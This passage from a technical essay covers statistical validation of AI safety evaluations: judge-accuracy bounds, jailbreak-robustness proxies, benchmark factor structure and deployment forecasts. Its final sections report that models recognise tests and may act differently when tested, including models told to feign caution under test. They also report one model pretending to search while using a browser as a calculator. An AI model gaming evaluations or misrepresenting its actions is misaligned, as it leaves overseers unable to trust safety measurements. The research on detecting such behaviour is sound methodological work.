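A developer who can't defend any assumption about shared errors can report a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that the verdicts don't narrow the range of possible prevalence at all unless the judges' errors are independent or there is outside knowledge of their accuracy. If each pattern of verdicts were as common among harmful responses as among harmless ones, any prevalence from 0% to 100% would match the counts. Assuming that harmful responses receive at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because equal numbers satisfy that assumption.

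Validated minimum accuracies do help. If a judge flags a share *m* of responses and has a sensitivity of at least *a* and a specificity of at least *b*, then

(*m* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ prevalence ≤ *m*/*a*

The upper limit holds because the judge flags at least a share *a* of the harmful responses, so *m* can't be less than *a* × prevalence. The lower limit is the prevalence if the judge flags every harmful response and as many harmless ones as its minimum specificity allows. With several judges, the prevalence must lie where all their ranges overlap, however the judges' errors are related. If the ranges don't overlap, and sampling error isn't the cause, at least one of the assumed minimum accuracies doesn't hold on the new data.

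In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of responses. With confidence limits adjusted for all three judges, its sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%. The prevalence must then be between 46.8% and 74.4%, which includes the true 65.0%. The other two judges were less accurate and didn't narrow the range. These formulas use only minimum accuracies, so they allow for a judge that is much better than its validation results suggest. If the developer also trusts similar upper limits for GPT-4, the Rogan-Gladen formula narrows the range to about 59% to 71%.

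The bounds also apply to model-behaviour pairs. In the running example, suppose people have verified the red team's successes, leaving 120 real ones. At least 12% of pairs are then vulnerable. If the team finds the harmful behaviour in 12 of 20 positive controls, its sensitivity is probably at least 36%, so at most 33% of pairs are vulnerable. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on how the proxy's or the suite's errors relate to the red team's. It does require planted weaknesses to be no easier to find than natural ones.

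Developers should store each judge's verdicts separately, because a count of two flags doesn't show whether they came from the two best judges. For the toxicity data, storing only the number of flags per response would widen the range from 21 points to 38. Both widths are calculated with the judges' measured accuracies instead of confidence limits.

### Human labels and leaving out a test

A small set of human labels improves the prevalence estimate even when the judges are worse than chance. When Zhang and Martinez labelled 10% of the items, the average error in prevalence fell from 12 points to 3 where J was positive, and from 27 points to 4 where J was zero or negative. A random sample would help less than the matched sample they used.

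With very few labels and weak judges, the model can still swap the two classes. When 5% of items were labelled and J was about 0.16, six of 15 fits ranked the remaining items in reverse. If the developer can label a random sample and needs only the overall rate of harmful responses, prediction-powered inference requires fewer assumptions than a latent class model, as Zhang and Martinez acknowledge.

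For model-behaviour pairs, verified red-team successes are an incomplete anchor because they exclude everything the red team missed. Positive controls can partly fill that gap, because the developer can run all three tests on them and count how often the tests miss the same ones. If the red team misses eight of 20 controls and the proxy misses seven of those eight but only one of the other 12, their errors are clearly related, at least for planted weaknesses.

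The developer can also repeat the estimate leaving out one test at a time. This requires at least four tests, because the basic model needs three. Suppose the developer adds a fourth test to the running example, and its errors are independent of the others'. Leaving out the proxy would give the red team's sensitivity correctly as 60%, while leaving out the new test would give 74%. The difference suggests that the proxy and the red team share errors. But if all four tests share the same blind spot, the estimates may hardly change whichever one the developer leaves out, as in the refusal example, where every set of three judges gives the same wrong answer.

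### What a safety study should report

Medical and veterinary researchers have a reporting guideline for Bayesian latent class studies of test accuracy, the EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM*, which Kostoulas and colleagues published in 2017. It extends STARD, the general guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies. It covers design, conduct and results, and asks researchers to explain and justify their priors. Readers can also use its checklist to assess finished studies. For the review *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*, three of the authors checked each study against every item in parallel and settled their disagreements by discussion.

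*Evaluation of detection methods for Echinococcus multilocularis in wild canids*, a study of tests for a tapeworm in foxes and raccoon dogs, reports its assumptions in enough detail for readers to question them. It gives the exact prior for every sensitivity and specificity and says that these priors came from expert opinion and earlier studies. It also states that its initial models assumed independent errors, and that the combined model had 14 free counts from three tests in two species. A reader can ask, for instance, whether the two PCR tests make independent errors, since both detect genetic material.

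Applied to red teaming, the guideline's approach would mean reporting at least:

- the definition of unsafe behaviour, the unit it applies to, and how the team selected its cases;
- what each test responds to, how many tries it allows, and any prompts, judges or training data it shares with another test;
- the number of cases with every pattern of results, separately for each population;
- the assumed dependence between tests, the reasons for it, and whether error rates may differ between populations;
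- the number of free counts and unknowns;
- every prior, its source, and how the results change under other reasonable priors;
- the software, the starting values, and the checks on convergence and fit;
- the estimates and their intervals under each plausible dependence structure, and with each test left out where the number of tests allows it;
- any human labels or positive controls, how the team chose them, and how often the tests made the same mistakes on them.

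## Validating scores that rank whole models

Latent class models need many cases, each either safe or unsafe. A developer who wants to rank whole AI models has a few dozen of them at most, and each has a score, such as an attack success rate (ASR), instead of a yes/no status. Converting the scores with a cut-off would discard information. For example, if every model with an ASR below 20% counted as safe, models at 1% and 19% would be treated as identical. Researchers therefore usually report a correlation to show how well one set of scores predicts another.

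### One plain request against 727 attacks

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether a fast score could stand in for a slow one. They used 300 harmful requests from AdvBench to test 33 open models. The slow test combined six kinds of attack, which together produced 727 versions of each request, and a model failed on a request if any version worked. This took about half an hour of computing per request on a powerful chip. The fastest proxy sent each request once, unaltered, which took about a second. Two other proxies used simple attacks that need more access to the model.

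| Proxy | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Prefilling attack | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The plain request gave the best ranking of the models, even though its attack success rate was generally below 5%, except on models that failed almost every time under the full set of attacks. A tau of 0.83 means that about one pair of models in twelve was in reversed order.

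The two tests measure very different quantities, so their similar rankings of the models are a real finding, but several features of the study probably raised the correlation. Both tests used the same 300 requests and counted a success only when the same two classifiers flagged the response. If those classifiers tend to miss harmful answers written in one model's style, that model looks safer on both tests.

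The models are also similar to one another. Nearly all are small, and 14 of the 24 public models on the published list belong to the Llama 3 or Mistral 7B families. The researchers made the rest of the 33 by fine-tuning one Llama 3 model. With 33 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.94 would run from about 0.88 to 0.97. If their similarity means these models provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.99.

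A request counts as a success if any of its 727 tries succeeds, so the chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tries. If the two classifiers together wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless responses, and these errors were independent, about 52% of requests would count as successes on a model that never gave a harmful answer.

The models also differed widely in safety, which made them easy to rank. Some had special training to resist attacks, and others had extra training only for capability. The standard formula for a narrower range is only a rough guide for rank correlations, but it suggests that a correlation of 0.94 would fall to about 0.81 among models with half the spread and 0.57 among models with a quarter. The drop matters because a developer choosing between two candidates for release is usually comparing models that are similarly safe.

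### When plain requests stop working

Plain requests can't distinguish between models that refuse nearly all of them. A model that complies with one in 500 will refuse all 300 requests in a test about 55% of the time, and so look the same as a model that never complies. Beyer and colleagues saw early signs of this problem among versions of Llama-3-8B. Several had a plain-request ASR near zero, and the linear correlation with the full test fell to 0.62, although the plain request still ranked the models at least as well as the other proxies did. With fewer than 50 requests, the other proxies ranked models better. They expect the number of requests needed to grow as models become more robust.

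*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) shows that models with the same score of zero for harmful answers can still differ in risk. Several open models refused every plain request in JailbreakBench when they always chose their most likely next word. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer among the other answers each model might have given, and the estimates differed between models by two orders of magnitude. They correlated with actual jailbreak success, so for models that score zero they may be a better proxy than the refusal rate.

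Results for larger and more varied models have also been less encouraging. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 recent models with and without five kinds of jailbreak, and report that the attacks substantially changed the safety rankings. Llama models looked robust to plain requests, but their ASR rose at least several-fold under attack. The ASR of Claude models changed little and sometimes fell. The paper gives no rank correlation, so we can't compare this result numerically with the 0.94. But a proxy that correctly ranks versions within one model family can fail to rank models from different companies if those companies train their models to refuse in different ways.

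Attacks can also change how harms rank by their rate of unsafe responses. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, violent crime had the lowest rate for plain requests (1.6%) and sexual content had the highest (20.3%). Under attack, the rates were 16.7% for violent crime and 17.7% for sexual content. Across all 11 kinds of harm, the rank correlation between the published rates for plain requests and those under attack is only 0.48.

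### A score validated against the wrong outcome

Some proxies predict danger from a prompt before the model answers. Developers often validate such a score by checking that it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then assume it will also pick out the attacks that succeed. Luo, Deng and colleagues tested that assumption with a score calculated from a model's internal activity (*Measuring the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

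Llama-3.1-8B received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in plain form and inside a jailbreak template. The danger score's AUC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones was 0.936 for plain requests and 0.803 for those in templates. The share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer was 5% in plain form and 27% in templates. Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, the score's AUC for predicting which would succeed was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.34). A successful attack therefore usually received a lower danger score than a failed one.

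A filter using this score, set to block about 6% of harmless requests, would have stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. It would still have stopped more successful attacks than random blocking. The researchers then used the same internal activity to train a new score on actual outcomes, and its AUC for success was 0.93, so the activity did contain the information needed to do better.

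The evidence is limited because there were only 27 successes, all identified by automated judges. A second judge accepted only 14 of them, although the AUC was again 0.22. On another model, Mistral, the score was close to chance. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a jailbreak may weaken the signals the score relies on and separately change whether the model complies.

These results concern prompts, not models, so they don't contradict the correlation of 0.94. A score could rank the prompts for one model badly and still rank models well. The results do support Xiao's point about substitute labels: a high AUC for harmful intent is weak evidence that a score predicts jailbreak success.

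### How noise lowers a correlation

Even a proxy that measures the right thing will correlate imperfectly with red teaming, because both scores contain noise. A score's reliability is the share of its variance between models that comes from real differences. When the noise in the two scores is independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(proxy's reliability × reference's reliability)

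Independent noise widens the spread of each score but doesn't change their covariance on average. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so noise shrinks it, an effect called attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.90 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.67, and a developer might reject a very good proxy.

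Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation, provided that the reliabilities are right. If they are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. They must also be estimated on a set of models similar to the one used for the correlation, because reliability depends on how much the models' true rates vary. Suppose a proxy has 300 prompts and the models' success rates average 3%, so each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. The proxy's reliability is 0.80 if the models' true rates have a standard deviation of two points, but 0.51 if the standard deviation is one point.

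A published reliability coefficient can't be read as a property of the judge, because it also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates this with a judge that marked short science answers against checklists. A common reliability coefficient was 0.52 for the judge's verdicts and also 0.52 for error-free verdicts. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

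Reliability is also hard to estimate from a handful of models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored about 60,000 responses from six leading models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The combined score had a reliability of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.88). Its correlation with even a perfect reference couldn't exceed 0.50 if its reliability were 0.25, or 0.94 if it were 0.88. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on the combined score.

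In the same study, asking the questions in open-ended instead of multiple-choice form moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras also ran the models inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts. One scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A proxy that tests the model without a scaffold could miss such a change completely.

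### When shared errors hide the noise

Attenuation assumes independent noise. Errors that come from a shared judge or shared prompts push the observed correlation up instead. The full formula adds a second term to the one above:

error correlation × √((1 − proxy's reliability) × (1 − reference's reliability))

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the two effects can cancel:

| True correlation | Correlation between errors | Observed correlation |
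|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

An observed correlation of 0.67 could therefore come from an excellent proxy with independent errors or a mediocre one with shared errors. If the errors were independent in the study by Beyer and colleagues, the observed correlation of 0.94 would require the two tests' reliabilities to have a product of at least 0.88, since the true correlation can't exceed 1. The tests may have been that reliable, given how much the models differed, but shared errors could also explain part of the correlation.

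A developer can check whether shared errors inflate the agreement between the proxy and the red team by running the two with different prompts and different judges. Rerunning the same prompts with the same judge overestimates reliability, because any error that recurs looks like a real difference between models. A second run should use new prompts and, if possible, another judge.

Another way to deal with a judge's errors is to grade every model relative to a fixed reference model. Maple and colleagues divide each model's rate of unsafe responses by the reference model's, and expect this to offset part of the error common to all models. But dividing the rates doesn't remove false alarms. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 5.85% of responses from a reference model whose true rate is 1%, and 8.4% from a model whose true rate is 4%, so the measured ratio is 1.4 when the true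 ratio is 4. On the benchmark's scale, the second model would be graded "Good" although its true ratio corresponds to "Poor".

On a set of responses that people had labelled, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but it flagged only 18.65% of those in the benchmark under attack. The error rates therefore don't carry over to the benchmark and can't be used to correct the models' scores. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise and acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ between models.

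### Three checks that need no labels

Sometimes there is no reference. For example, a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot may find no labelled safety benchmark in Norwegian for its kind of work. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for this situation in *When No Benchmark Exists* and apply them to their own tool, SimpleAudit. A language model called the auditor holds a short conversation with the target model, and a judge grades the transcript. Each target receives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

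1. **The score should respond to a known difference in safety.** The researchers compared ordinary models with copies of the same size from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, the AUC for telling the two kinds apart was between 0.89 and 1.00.
2. **The target should matter more than the measuring tools.** They varied the target, auditor and judge and calculated how much each affected the score. The results, as partial eta squared, were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.
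3. **The score should be stable when the test is repeated.** They ran every combination ten times. For the ordinary models, a single run was on average 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was 0.9 points away.

Partial eta squared divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Because it leaves out the other factors, it isn't a share of the total, and the three figures add up to more than 1. If the factors don't overlap, the target still explains the most variation, but only about 39% of the total. The auditor explains about 14% and the judge about 12%, leaving over a third unexplained.

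The result also depends on which auditors and judges are used. When the researchers added a GPT-5 model in both roles, the three figures became about 0.46, 0.39 and 0.18. A strong auditor pushed even the safer models' scores towards the bottom of the scale, where the differences between them disappeared. Gautam and colleagues note that such an auditor is useful for red teaming but ruins a comparison between models, and they advise choosing an auditor whose ability matches that of the target models.

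The stability figure makes the scores look more stable than they are, because an average of nine runs is bound to be close to an average of ten that includes the same nine. If single runs are typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and the variation is roughly normal, a ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Two new ten-run averages for the same model would often differ by five points. These figures come from a set of only eight scenarios. Scores on the 36 scenarios the researchers used for their main comparison seem to vary less.

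### Easy contrasts and close ones

A model that can't refuse is an extreme case, so comparing it with an ordinary model leaves out the difficult cases. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If scores vary normally from run to run, an AUC of 0.98 means that the two models' average scores are about 2.9 standard deviations apart. For models that are closer together, the chance that the safer one scores higher on a single run falls quickly:

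| Gap between the models | Chance that the safer one scores higher |
|---|---|
| Full gap | 98% |
| Half | 85% |
| A quarter | 70% |
| A tenth | 58% |

Averaging ten runs would raise the 70% to about 95%, but it wouldn't remove a judge's consistent preference for one model's style.

Gautam and colleagues' main comparison, which tested the Borealis and Gemma 3 model families at four sizes, includes some of these closer cases. Borealis scored higher at every size, but its lead was 14.2 points at the second smallest size and only 0.8 at the smallest, which is within the variation between runs. Despite its higher overall scores, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma 3 on questions about language at three of the four sizes. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the scores, differences, critical failures and uncertainty together instead of a single ranking.

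Gautam and colleagues describe the three checks as necessary but not sufficient. The contrast covers only safety that comes from training a model to refuse, and local experts still have to decide whether the scenarios represent the real risks. A simple search for refusal phrases would probably pass all three checks, because it would separate out the copies that can't refuse, its scores would depend mostly on the target, and it would give the same result each time it read the same transcript. But it would also fail a model that helped a user safely without refusing. They suggest trying the checks on deliberately bad tools next, which would show how many the checks can reject.

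### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

Ranking models by safety assumes that safety is a single quantity. Researchers can test this assumption with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a few underlying factors. It is a counterpart of latent class analysis for continuous scores.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They began with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each prompt as an exam question. The chance that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

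1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the prompt separates abler models from less able ones. This gave each model eight abilities, and the researchers ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two explained 69%, and three explained 77% and fitted well.

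| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

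The number of factors is less certain than the finding that there is more than one. One version of the standard test supports two factors instead of three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between the two results. The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks score answers. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight that search for fixed phrases, so they may share errors that the other six don't. That would also help explain why AdvBench and HarmBench fall under different factors even though their requests are very similar.

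Because of the negative correlations, a ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind go into the average. Suppose model A scores 94% on every test of refusing harmful requests and 40% on a test of answering harmless ones, while model B scores 84% and 80%. With one test of each kind, B leads by 82% to 67%. With five refusal tests and one test of harmless requests, as in this suite, A leads by 85% to 83%. Adding near-copies of a test already in the average can therefore reverse the ranking. Averaging the two factors separately and stating their weights would at least show readers how much each factor counts.

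The same study shows how easily a high rank correlation can arise. For refusal strictness, 25 random prompts reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of held-out models with a correlation of 0.90, and 25 well-chosen prompts reached 0.94. These short tests save a lot of money, but they reproduce whatever the full benchmark measures, including its faults. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that a short test's agreement with the full benchmark doesn't show that either predicts safety in real use, and that research on such prediction has barely begun.

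### Predicting behaviour after release

The most direct validation compares a model's scores before release with its behaviour afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes error-prone models that scored similarly on benchmarks to more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only in use.

The most detailed comparison is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. A grader measured how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used these rates as forecasts. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations.

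They compared this simulation method with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The comparison covers only disallowed content in one company's models, but direct evidence about tests made up of difficult prompts is rare. It suggests that such tests provide little information about which of two successive models will misbehave more in ordinary use.

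The simulation's forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates, on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, though, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. A harder test is whether the simulation beats a forecast that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. Its largest error was on using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to reduce.

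Outside researchers can't use private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would correspond to a tau of only about 0.28. In both versions, the same grader measured the forecast and the outcome, so any mistakes it repeats make the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

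One likely reason ordinary tests predict poorly is that models can recognise them. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but if some models do, the ranking could change.

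Developers can look for signs that a model behaves differently when tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and in real use, and cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for odd patterns of answers, such as a model failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible when tested. When a model did this on only some prompts, the pattern revealed it in at least 80% of runs. When a model did it on every prompt, the pattern revealed it in only 35% of runs, but a comparison with the model's earlier scores revealed it in 84%. A model trained to hide the change might be harder to detect.

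Good forecasts of ordinary use still leave out rare failures and determined attackers. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Past conversations also contain few examples of what people will try once a model gains new abilities, so the researchers recommend continuing to run tests designed to find extreme failures.
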